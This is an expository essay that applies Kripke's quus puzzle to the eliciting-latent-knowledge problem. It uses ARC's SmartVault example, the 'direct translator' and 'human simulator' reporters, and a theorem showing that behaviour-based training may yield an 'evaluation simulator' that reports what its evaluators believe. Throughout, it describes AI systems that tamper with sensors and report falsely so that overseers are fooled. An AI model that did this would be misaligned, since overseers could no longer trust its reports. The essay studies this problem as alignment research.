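# Rule-Following Skepticism and Which Function a Trained Reporter Has Learned

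## The quus puzzle and the trained reporter

Rule-following skepticism, a position in the philosophy of language, holds that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means one thing by a word rather than another, or follows one rule rather than another. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the position its best-known form in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, with a puzzle about addition. Two functions can agree on every case a person has dealt with and still differ on future cases, and the puzzle is which of the two she has been using.

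The same question arises for a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure tunes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of training examples. If two functions agree on every training example, the match does not show which one the network has learned. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network may conform to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat, or to the rule that slitted pupils do.

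More hangs on the question when people train a network to tell them things that they cannot check. Suppose that every answer in training was both true and what a human checker believed. The network may have learned to report the truth, or it may have learned to predict human belief, and the two come apart as soon as a human would be mistaken. Researchers call the problem of training a system to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). "Latent" here means hidden from the people who ask. A fact can be latent even for people who receive the same data as the machine: Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone whose laser range readings stream to a human who cannot interpret them. (Their paper also proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior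 is certain to produce an honest system.)

### Addition and quus

A function takes inputs to outputs, and always gives the same output for the same inputs. Addition takes 2 and 3 to 5. Kripke's puzzle concerns a person who has added many pairs of numbers, all of them smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic objects that she should have answered 5. He does not dispute that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. His suggestion is that her "+" never stood for addition in the first place, and that she has always used it for another function, which Kripke calls quus:

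> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and 110 for 55 and 55. For 68 and 57, neither number is less than 57, so the second line of the definition applies and quus gives 5. One number of 57 or more is enough, so 57 quus 1 is also 5. The two functions disagree on every such pair, because a true sum that includes a number of 57 or more is itself at least 57. They agree whenever both numbers are less than 57, as they were in all the person's past sums.

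The lecture *Kripkenstein* (2009) stresses that quus, though strange, is exactly as well defined as addition, and that a community could have decided to use the "+" sign for it. In the lecture's example, a customer buys two textbooks, one for $68 and one for $57, and tells herself "57 + 68 = 5, so I owe $5." Her equation is false if she means addition by "+" and true if she means quus.

This is why checking the arithmetic does not help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because 68 plus 57 is 125, whatever anyone means by any sign, but it correctly answers the written question "68 + 57 = ?" only if "+" stands for addition. The skeptic accepts the arithmetic and argues that nothing made her sign stand for addition.

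The number 57 in the puzzle is a placeholder for a number larger than any a person has added. Readers will have added larger numbers than 57, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), some number beyond a person's experience always exists, because a person is finite and the series of natural numbers is not. If someone has added numbers up to a million, a version of quus that departs from addition beyond a million fits her record, and so do infinitely many other variants.

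The puzzle also arises outside mathematics. Claudine Verheggen repeats Kripke's example of the word "table" in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a collection of essays she edited. Someone visiting Paris for the first time sees a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower and calls it a table. Perhaps she has always meant "tabair", where a tabair is any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair found there. Her past uses fit both meanings. Kripke did not endorse the skeptic's views, but presented them as an argument that had struck him when reading Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Commentators often credit them to a composite figure, "Kripkenstein".

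### The SmartVault

The version of the question that concerns trained networks comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The building is full of sensors and of moving parts, called actuators, that can stop a thief. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to work the actuators, so they build an AI system to do it for them.

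The core of that system is a predictor, a network that models the situation. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted video they would approve.

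The scheme's weakness is that people judge the video and not the room. Some action sequences end with the diamond safe. Others end with a fake in its place, or with the diamond gone and a camera altered to keep showing it. If the videos look the same, a search that scores only videos gives these outcomes the same score. The owners could install more cameras to watch one another. Christiano and his coauthors favor such care but do not want to rely on it, since it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

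The owners look instead to the predictor. To forecast correctly that an altered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must in some way take account of the alteration. The information the owners lack is therefore somewhere in its internal state, the numbers it computes while producing a video. So they add to the network a second output part, which the ARC report calls the reporter. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal state, and its task is to answer questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

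The owners have to train the reporter on questions with known answers. They cannot use the cases they care about most, those in which nobody can tell what happened, because the human answers would often be wrong. They can use easier cases, such as those in the ARC report, where a weak AI runs the actuators during training and its plans are simple enough for a person to follow by examining the video and the list of actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the sensors, but only in ways that are extremely obvious to the people who label the data. The owners hope that a reporter with a perfect record on these cases will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI runs the vault.

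### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both have a perfect record. To define the reporters precisely, they assume that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached. They do not claim that real networks work this way. They are looking for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, and a simplified case is enough for that.

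The *direct translator* answers questions by translating the predictor's representation of the world into the human's terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and answers with the human's value that covers that point. If the predictor's state places the diamond in a robber's pack, the direct translator answers "inside a robber's pack", even if the video suggests that the diamond is safe.

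The *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part of the video from the predictor. It then works out what a human would conclude from seeing these alone, and reports that. It reports a theft if a human would spot it, but if a human would be fooled, it reports that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor's state contains the information that it is not. In the ARC report's phrasing, the human simulator fills in what the human would believe, rather than what the human should believe, as the other reporter does.

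The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training cases, because the owners chose cases in which people get the answer right. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one would result from gradient descent, the usual procedure for tuning a network's weights. They also assume that the labels contain no mistakes, which favors the direct translator, because the human simulator would copy any mistakes and score better. In much of the rest of their report, they look for ways to penalize the human simulator for something other than its answers.

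The direct translator is loosely defined. Its definition presupposes a correct mapping from the predictor's variables to human ones, and ARC concedes in a footnote to its report that it cannot say precisely what that mapping should do or why one should expect it to exist. Informally, ARC reasons that the predictor's model and the human's model both predict well because each corresponds to reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's. ARC thinks that for a question as plain as whether a diamond is in a room, the right answer is clear enough without a general theory. Both terms are still in use, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses them to introduce the ELK problem.

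### A two-bit example

The contrast fits into an example small enough to write out in full. It is an invented simplification of the SmartVault. The predictor's internal state holds two bits:

- D is 1 if the diamond is in the room, and 0 if it is not.
- S is 1 if there is an undetected screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of a diamond, and 0 if there is no such screen.

In the ARC report, a robber puts up a fake screen that later rips and reveals the theft. The screen in the example here never rips, and no viewer can tell it from the real scene. The camera therefore shows a diamond if the diamond is in the room (D), the screen is up (S), or both. A viewer believes what the camera shows, so she believes the diamond is in the room exactly when "D or S" holds.

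The reporter answers one question, "Is the diamond in the room?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direct translator outputs D, while the human simulator outputs "D or S". Training covers only the states where S = 0, because those are the only states where the owners can trust what they see.

| D (diamond) | S (screen) | Situation | In training? | Direct translator: D | Human simulator: D or S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
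| 0 | 0 | The room is empty and looks empty | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | The diamond is there and is visible | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | The diamond has gone and the screen shows one | No | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | The diamond is there, behind a screen that shows one | No | 1 | 1 |

The two reporters differ only when D = 0 and S = 1, which is the successful theft. In the last row, the viewer is looking at a picture rather than the diamond, but her belief happens to be true, so both reporters output 1. A test in that state would go beyond the training cases but still not distinguish the reporters.

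Two other functions also fit the training cases. A function of two bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of four states, so there are sixteen such functions. Training fixes the output in two of the states, which leaves four functions that fit. Besides D and "D or S", the other two are "D and not S", which gives 1 only for a diamond with no screen in front of it, and the function that gives 1 when exactly one of D and S holds. Neither of these is a natural candidate for what a reporter might learn.

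The example leaves out tampering that the viewer can detect, since S stands only for tampering that she cannot. The training data in the ARC report also include obvious tampering, so a reporter there does encounter blocked or altered cameras before deployment. A third bit could represent obvious tampering, but it would not help to choose between the two reporters, because the viewer would answer correctly and both reporters would give the same answer as her. Real viewers also have degrees of confidence, and a real predictor does not come with a labeled bit for the diamond. The direct translator in the example only has to copy one bit, but its task may be far harder in a large network.

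### The two puzzles compared

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's puzzle to language models, which are networks trained on text. They replace the speaker's finite history of use with a finite set of training data. The same substitution connects the quus puzzle to the trained reporter.

| | Kripke's speaker | The SmartVault's reporter |
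|---|---|---|
| Cases so far | Sums of numbers below 57 | Training states, with S = 0 |
| Function people expect | Addition | Direct translator, D |
| Rival that fits equally well | Quus | Human simulator, "D or S" |
| Boundary | One of the numbers reaches 57 | The tampering escapes detection |
| A case that separates them | 68 + 57: 125 or 5 | D = 0, S = 1: 0 or 1 |

The two cases match closely, but quus is a more far-fetched rival than the human simulator. Kripke grants that the quus hypothesis is wild, and no teacher worries that a pupil has picked it up. The ARC report mentions a reporter much like quus, which answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", but sets it aside because realistic regularization (pressure during training against needlessly complicated solutions) would probably get rid of it. The report does not dismiss the human simulator in this way. People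 produced the training labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions, so a reporter that imitates them reproduces the process that generated the data, whereas nothing in the speaker's history is connected to quus in this way.

Kripke's skeptic and the owners of the vault also have different questions. The skeptic asks what a sign meant, and he would still ask this if the speaker went on to answer 125. The owners want to know whether their reporter will output 0 when the diamond is gone.

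In both puzzles, new data can rule out one wrong function and still fit another that goes wrong only in cases further out. A speaker who adds 68 and 57 and gets 125 has ruled out the original quus, but the skeptic can replace it with a function that departs from addition at some larger number. The owners of the SmartVault can also extend their training data. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result herself, since she knows what she did. Some states with S = 1 would then enter the training set with the correct answer, and a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get them wrong. But a reporter could simulate a better viewer, one who checks systematically for every trick the operator might have thought of. That reporter fits the enlarged data as well as the direct translator does. It fails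 only on tampering that is beyond human understanding, such as an attack that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows.

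## What finite training leaves open, and what the skeptic denies

The owners of the SmartVault and Kripke's skeptic both start from a finite record that fits more than one function. The owners conclude that they do not know which reporter they have, while the skeptic concludes that there was never any fact about what the speaker meant. A choice between hypotheses is *underdetermined* when the evidence fits several of them, though a fact may still make one of them true. It is *indeterminate* when no fact makes one hypothesis true rather than its rivals. If the footprints outside a house fit two burglary suspects equally well, the evidence underdetermines who broke in, but there is still a fact about who did.

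### Four questions about a reporter

A person who asks which function a reporter has learned may be asking any of four things:

- Selection: which of the functions that fit the data will training produce?
- Detection: can an observer tell from the reporter's behavior which function it is?
- Computation: is there a fact about which function the network computes?
- Meaning: is there a fact about what the network's answers mean?

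In the two-bit vault, four functions fit the training data. Selection among them is a matter of cause and effect. It depends on the training procedure, the layout of the network and its starting weights, so two teams with the same data could end up with different reporters. Detection is a matter of evidence. Owners who see the reporter only in states without a screen cannot tell the four functions apart, however often they run it. The computation question looks easier, because a working network would give some output in each of the four states, and four outputs pick out one function. (Whether outputs that a network would give, but never does, can settle the matter is a question about dispositions.)

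If the owners ran the reporter in all four states and its outputs matched D every time, they would have answered the other three questions for a vault this small, but not the meaning question. An output of 1 might mean "the diamond is in the room" or "someone who could look behind every screen would believe the diamond is in the room". Both sentences are true in the same two states and false in the other two, so no output favors one reading over the other.

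The number of functions that fit grows quickly with the size of the vault. A situation described by *n* bits has N = 2ⁿ possible states. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign 0 or 1 to those states, and correct labels for *k* of them leave 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ functions that fit, so each further label halves the count. In the two-bit vault, a correct label for the successful theft would leave only D and "D and not S", and a label for the last state would leave D alone. With ten bits there are 1,024 states, and labels for 1,000 of them still leave 2²⁴ functions, or about 16.8 million. Most of these are arbitrary patterns that training would probably never find. The count shows only that the data do not determine which function is learned, so something else about training must.

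### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues state the owners' difficulty in general terms and prove a theorem about it. They describe the training environment with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what an agent does, and a utility variable scores the result. An arrow into a decision variable marks information the agent has when it decides.

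In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so a good system may be able to infer it, but the developers do not observe it and cannot make the score depend on it directly. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the utility.

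A variable is observable for an agent at a decision if an arrow runs from the variable to that decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. The planet remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846.

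Friedl and her or his coauthors' definition of an agent is abstract.

An agent supplies a policy, a rule for choosing answers from the available information, for every probability distribution over the environment. The agent is *robustly capable* if each policy earns the highest expected score under its distribution. Suppose the wind gauge at the weather station jams and always shows no wind. If a robustly capable agent's score depends on the real weather and the agent has learned of the fault, it will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

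An honest answer gives the agent's own best guess. Let *x* stand for what the agent observes and Y for the variable in the question. The answer *a* is honest if, for every possible value *y*,

> Pr(Y = a | x) ≥ Pr(Y = y | x)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A truthful answer is one that is true, so an answer can be honest without being truthful. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 percent accuracy is honest when he repeats one of their rare mistakes, but what he says is false. The difference disappears for agents with enough skill and information. Friedl and colleagues prove, for almost all environments that meet two technical conditions, that if an agent's observations are enough to identify the value of Y, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct. Developers who could reward true answers in every situation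 would therefore be rewarding honest ones.

Developers can reward only what they judge to be true, however, so the theorem includes an evaluator, who scores each answer by comparing it with her own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, which is the human simulator without the assumption that the evaluator is human. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another distribution. According to the theorem, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

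The proof compares a truth rule, which gives a point for the most probable true value of the variable, with an agreement rule, which gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers earn the point under both rules. An agent that is perfect by the agreement rule in every situation therefore also has a perfect training record by the truth rule, so an indifferent strategy may produce that agent. Outside training, when the evaluator makes a mistake, the agent makes it too. In the two-bit vault, the truth rule rewards answers that match D and the agreement rule rewards answers that match "D or S".

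The conclusion depends heavily on the word "indifferent". The paper defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either. If developers grant that training may produce any agent with a perfect record, and that some evaluation simulator has one, it follows immediately that training may produce that simulator. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome, and it does not apply to developers who have good reason to think their algorithm avoids evaluation simulators.

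The paper's abstract extends the result to every strategy based only on feedback about behavior. Strictly, this goes further than the theorem. Feedback on behavior cannot separate two agents that behave alike in training, but the algorithm that uses the feedback may still favor one of them, for example because its network is simpler. The broader claim holds as long as the developers know of no such bias. A strategy that examines a network's internal workings need not be indifferent between the two agents, and Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback from such methods in future work.

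A companion theorem reaches a stronger conclusion for evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is robustly capable there is an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would lose points. The two-bit vault would be an example if its training data included a successful theft that a fooled viewer had labeled 1, since the function D would no longer fit the data. Unpredictable random mistakes need not have this effect.

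These theorems address selection and detection. Developers who have only the training record cannot distinguish two agents that share it, or be certain which one they will get. The theorems assume that the computation and meaning questions have answers. An agent is defined as a map from distributions to policies, so there is a fact about which map it is. Every variable has a unique name that the developers and the agent share, so there is a fact about what each question and answer concerns. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the shared variables as a limitation and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model.

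Honesty also presupposes that the system has beliefs. Philosophers have no generally accepted theory of belief, as the paper notes in an appendix. Representationalists identify beliefs with internal representations, while dispositionalists define them by their connection to behavior. The paper represents beliefs as a causal model and makes no claim about minds or consciousness. It relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of its authors, which shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible across many changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it.

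That earlier theorem takes the agent's goal as given. When the goal is in doubt, the same answer can have two explanations. A reporter that outputs 1 during a theft might have the goal of reporting the truth but a wrong model of the room, which would make it honest but mistaken. Or it might have the goal of agreeing with the viewer and a correct model, which would make it dishonest. The SmartVault provides some independent evidence, because the predictor could not forecast the video correctly without accounting for the tampering.

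### Better data and better simulators

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for better training data as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a plausible situation in which it fails. To win a round, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

Labels from the person who operated the vault rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that nobody touched the camera.

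Checking everything a person could think of may take too much computation, so the breaker settles for a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the human's picture of the world. This reporter sometimes misses the operator's tampering, but only when the predictor has missed it too. The direct translator is also wrong in those cases, so no case in the training data favors it.

The builder next proposes using AI assistants to improve human understanding of the world. The assistants would speed up proposing hypotheses and running experiments, and an operator with their help could stage tampering that no unaided person would understand. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that developers can train such assistants safely. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than science does. A more powerful version of AlphaFold, a system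 that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than one that could also explain why they fold as they do.

The amount of computation matters because the aim is a solution that adds only a little to what training the same AI already requires. The assistants could use up that extra computation before people had learned everything that the predictor's model contains. A reporter that reasons within the best understanding people could reach under that limit would then fit all the labels but still miss tampering that exploited what they had not learned.

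The builder can also try to apply gradient descent to the human's picture of the world. In a proposal called imitative generalization, a search looks for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best, and people then adopt that change. The breaker answers that the best net for prediction may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. People who adopted such a net could predict every video but still couldn't label whether the diamond was in the room.

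As with quus, each improvement rules out one wrong function but leaves another. However, a new variant of quus always exists, while the breaker's replies depend on claims about the world that could be false, such as the claim that gradient descent is more efficient than science. The ARC researchers require only that these claims be plausible, because they want a strategy that works in the worst case. In a particular real system, the operator's labels might be enough.

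Ontology mismatch also differs from the earlier failures because people cannot produce the labels. They do not know which states of the new net are states with a diamond in the room. With the operator's labels and with AI-assisted science, people can produce labels, but a wrong function fits them. Christiano and colleagues compare ontology mismatch to being given the code of our universe by aliens who simulate it, along with the means to run it. We could watch the code produce our world, but we would still have to work out which parts of it corresponded to the things we care about. They hope that the right correspondence would be obvious once someone found it. That hope assumes an answer to the meaning question, that there is a right correspondence to find. They turn to the reporter's internal workings for the selection problem, since many reporters fit the data and some of those will behave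 badly elsewhere.

### Kripke's argument

Kripke's skeptic starts from the same shortage of examples. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes the passage in which Kripke explains it. The speaker never told herself that 68 + 57 should come to 125. She takes herself to be applying the same function as before, but she gave herself "only a finite number of examples" of that function. This shows that her past sums underdetermine what she meant. The skeptic needs several more premises to reach indeterminacy:

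1. The speaker's past uses of "+" fit both addition and quus.
2. If she meant addition, some fact made it so.
3. That fact must select addition over quus, and so fix the correct answer to every sum, including sums she has never considered.
4. The fact must also show why she is justified in answering "125".
5. No fact about her meets these conditions.
6. Therefore no fact made it true that she meant addition.

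The skeptic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, does not question the speaker's memory. He grants her access to every fact about her behavior and her mind that could bear on what she meant, and lets her cite any of them. If she still cannot name a suitable fact, he argues, there is no such fact. This is why most commentators read the argument as a claim about what exists rather than what people can know, although the encyclopedia notes that the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg disagrees.

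The skeptic begins by asking about the past because he has to use words with their present meanings to state his challenge. Once he has argued that no fact settled what the speaker meant in the past, he extends the conclusion to the present, because present facts are of the same kinds as past ones.

Premise 3 is widely accepted, since a word that applied correctly to anything would have no meaning. Premise 4 is more controversial. Kripke holds that meaning is normative, so if the speaker means addition, she ought to answer "125", whatever she will say. Some philosophers agree that meaning creates such obligations. Others reply that a word can have conditions of correct use without obliging anyone to use it correctly.

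Premise 5 needs the most argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten candidate facts that the skeptic examines and rejects. One is that the speaker had a procedure in mind. To add *x* and *y*, she counts out *x* marbles and then *y* marbles, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The skeptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was formed by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items. In that case the answer is 5. If she gives a further rule for using "count", the skeptic can ask the same question about the words in that rule. Either the rules go on forever, or they stop at one that supposedly cannot have a deviant reading, and she has to explain why not.

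Another candidate is that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that does not consist in anything else. The skeptic calls this reply desperate but admits that it "may in a sense be irrefutable". He objects that such a state would be mysterious, because a finite mind would somehow contain the answers to indefinitely many sums. He has separate objections to dispositions, to machines that embody a function, and to simplicity. But because he is arguing by elimination, he has to refute every candidate, and he has only objected that this one is mysterious.

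The philosopher George Wilson distinguishes two conclusions a reader might draw from this. The basic one is that no facts about a speaker constitute her meaning something by a word. The radical one is that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke accepts the basic conclusion but calls the radical one "insane and intolerable", and he tries to avoid it with an account based on agreement within a community.

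### Hume's problem and Goodman's grue

Kripke calls the puzzle a new form of skepticism, but he also compares it with older arguments. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* lists four philosophers whose work he likens to it, including David Hume and Nelson Goodman, and questions how original the puzzle can be given these comparisons. The puzzle does differ from Hume's and Goodman's.

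Hume asked what justifies the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen, but this assumes that nature will continue uniformly, and Hume found no rational justification for the assumption. His problem is one of underdetermination, because the evidence so far doesn't settle whether the sun will rise, though tomorrow's observation will. Kripke's skeptic lets the speaker see everything, and claims that there is still no fact about what she meant.

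Goodman showed in the 1940s and 1950s that an appeal to uniformity does not determine which uniformities to expect. He defined a new word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a time *t* if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. If every emerald examined before *t* has been green, then every one has also been grue, so each is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalizations imply different colors for emeralds not examined before *t*: green on the first and blue on the second.

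Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The two-bit vault has a similar symmetry. Let X be 1 when exactly one of D and S holds. In the training states, X and D are always equal. Someone who treats X and S as the basic bits would define D as 1 when exactly one of X and S holds, and D would look like the contrived rival.

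Goodman's riddle about emeralds is still a case of underdetermination, because there is a fact about what color an emerald first examined after *t* will be. Kripke turns the riddle into a puzzle about meaning by suggesting that a speaker may always have meant grue by "green". Examining an emerald after *t* will show whether it is green, but not what she meant by "green" before *t*. She may recall pointing at a sample and deciding to apply "green" to everything of the same color, but the skeptic suggests that by "same color" she meant "same schmolor", a relation that holds among grue things.

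In contrast, Kowalenko argues in *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox* that the puzzles about grue and quus are both instances of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam claimed that one can systematically swap what the words of a language refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence. If he is right, knowing which sentences are true isn't enough to know what the words refer to. Kowalenko holds that "grue" and "quus" come from swaps of this kind, and that philosophers need a single solution to all three problems.

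The swap has to extend to the whole language, since "grue" would otherwise clash with what people say about color samples, dates and eyesight. Kowalenko discusses an objection by Sydney Shoemaker, who doubted that anyone could extend it that far. Shoemaker also argued that, even if someone could, a speaker of the green language and a speaker of the grue language could not agree after *t* about whose prediction had failed. For the trained reporter, the swap bears only on the meaning question. Reassigning what "diamond" refers to would change what the reporter's answers are about without changing any of its outputs. A reporter that outputs 1 during a theft would still output 1, so solving Putnam's problem would not help the owners predict which reporter training will produce.

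### Which premises apply to a network

The training set takes the place of the speaker's past sums, and it is also finite. The skeptic grants us complete access to the speaker's mind as well. Such access to a person is a thought experiment, whereas engineers can copy every weight of a network and every number it computes. They may not understand what they have copied, but the skeptic's argument does not depend on limits to their knowledge.

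Addition is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers, but a typical reporter has a finite number of possible inputs, though far too many to list, because it reads an internal state of fixed size stored with limited precision. The claim that the relevant fact must cover infinitely many cases therefore assumes that the network computes a function that extends beyond the inputs it can receive. People make this assumption about a pocket calculator when they say that it adds. The owners do not need to make it about their reporter, because they care only about the states that could arise in the vault.

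By the owners' standard, an output of 1 during a theft is wrong whichever function the network computes. Kripke's premises about correctness and justification concern a different standard, set by what the speaker herself meant. Applying them to the reporter requires the larger assumption that it means something by its answers or follows a rule, so that some of its outputs could be errors by that rule. The meaning question requires such an assumption, but the selection and detection questions do not, and neither does the computation question if it asks only for a list of inputs and outputs.

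The list of candidate facts also changes for a network. A speaker can appeal to a mental image or a feeling of meaning addition, but it is an open question whether a network has anything comparable. Dispositions, internal machinery and simplicity remain candidates. The designers' intentions and the training objective they wrote down are new candidates that do not appear on Kripke's list for a speaker. To extend his conclusion to networks, a skeptic would have to reject these as well.

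If a network's answers have content, the skeptic's argument applies to them even though they come from a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Paul Boghossian's observation that the argument depends on features of content and assumes nothing about what has the content. The argument therefore applies to the owners too. If it succeeds, no fact about them settles what they meant by "Is the diamond in the room?", and the standard by which they call the reporter's answer wrong is in as much doubt as the answer's meaning.

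## Whether the network's dispositions settle which function it learned

The simplest answer to the skeptic is that a network's dispositions determine which function it learned. A *disposition* is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. A reporter's weights stay fixed after training, and together with an input they determine its output. So there is a fact about what the reporter in the two-bit vault would output when the diamond is gone and a screen hides the loss (D = 0, S = 1), even if nobody ever runs that case. If it would output 0, it does not compute "D or S", and if it would output 1, it does not compute D.

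Kripke considers the same answer for human speakers. On this view, a speaker means addition by "+" because she is disposed to answer "x + y = ?" with the sum. Even if she had never worked out 68 + 57, she would have said 125 if asked, and quus does not give that answer.

The appeal to dispositions is more convincing for a network than for a person. Kripke's skeptic can make quus depart from addition only at numbers too large for the speaker to handle, so that none of the answers she would give distinguish the two functions. But the direct translator and the human simulator differ on a state that the predictor can produce and the reporter can read. A person also changes during questioning, because she learns, tires and remembers her earlier answers, whereas engineers can copy a network, run the copies on as many inputs as they like, and start every run from the same weights.

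When software picks its answers at random, the weights and the input determine a probability for each answer. Computers may also round numbers differently, which can occasionally change an output, so a full description of the disposition has to include how the machine does its arithmetic. Once engineers have specified this, there is a fact about what the network would output, or how probable each output is.

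The owners may still be unable to find out what the fact is. In the two-bit vault they could set S to 1 and read the output. In a real vault they could feed the reporter any internal state they liked, but they might not recognize which states were successful thefts. Dispositions therefore help with the computation question but don't make detection any easier. Kripke's skeptic also wants a fact that fixes what the speaker's sign means. Kripke objects that her dispositions can't do this because they are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and concern what she will say rather than what she should say.

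### Finitude

A speaker's dispositions cover only part of the addition table, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished hearing the question. Kripke redefines quus to agree with addition for every pair she is disposed to add and to give 5 for the rest, so every answer she would give fits both functions.

A network's dispositions can also fail to settle which function it learned. Imagine a network that can take two numbers of up to 20 digits each. Its weights determine an output for all 10⁴⁰ pairs, and suppose every output is the correct sum. These outputs fit addition, but they also fit a function that gives the sum for numbers of up to 20 digits and gives 5 whenever either number is longer. The network's outputs cannot distinguish the two functions, because it cannot receive the inputs on which they differ.

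The reporter's list of outputs is finite too, whereas "the diamond is in the room" is true or false of infinitely many situations, including rooms that no SmartVault will ever contain and situations too complex for the predictor to represent. Two situations might put the predictor in the same state, although the diamond is present in one and a perfect fake has replaced it in the other. The reporter would then give the same output in both, and its dispositions would not determine whether that output was wrong in one of them or meant something weaker that was true in both. The owners can accept this, since the weights determine an output for every state that can arise in their vault.

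Philosophers who want dispositions to fix meaning need more than that, and several appeal to idealized conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Blackburn's example of an ordinary glass, which is disposed to break in indefinitely many places, including near the star Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a speaker might be disposed to give the sum of numbers she will never reach.

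In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) defended appeals to idealized dispositions up to a point. Kripke had objected that nobody can tell what a person would say if her brain were stuffed with extra matter. Boghossian replied that nobody knows everything that would be true of an ideal gas either, but people do know that its volume would vary inversely with its pressure. He added that only some idealizations are legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that does not mean it can overtake one. Philosophers had no systematic account of which idealizations to allow, and Boghossian thought it was up to Kripke to show that the ones needed for meaning were of the wrong kind.

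By 2015 he was arguing against them himself. The glass could have the same physical structure near Alpha Centauri as it has on earth, but to add extremely large numbers a speaker might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she has the potential to become world champion. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, makes a similar point about a diamond cup. The cup would break if someone first gave it the microscopic structure of ordinary glass and then struck it, but this does not make it fragile now. By the same reasoning, what a reporter would output after more training, or with a larger internal state, is not one of its present dispositions.

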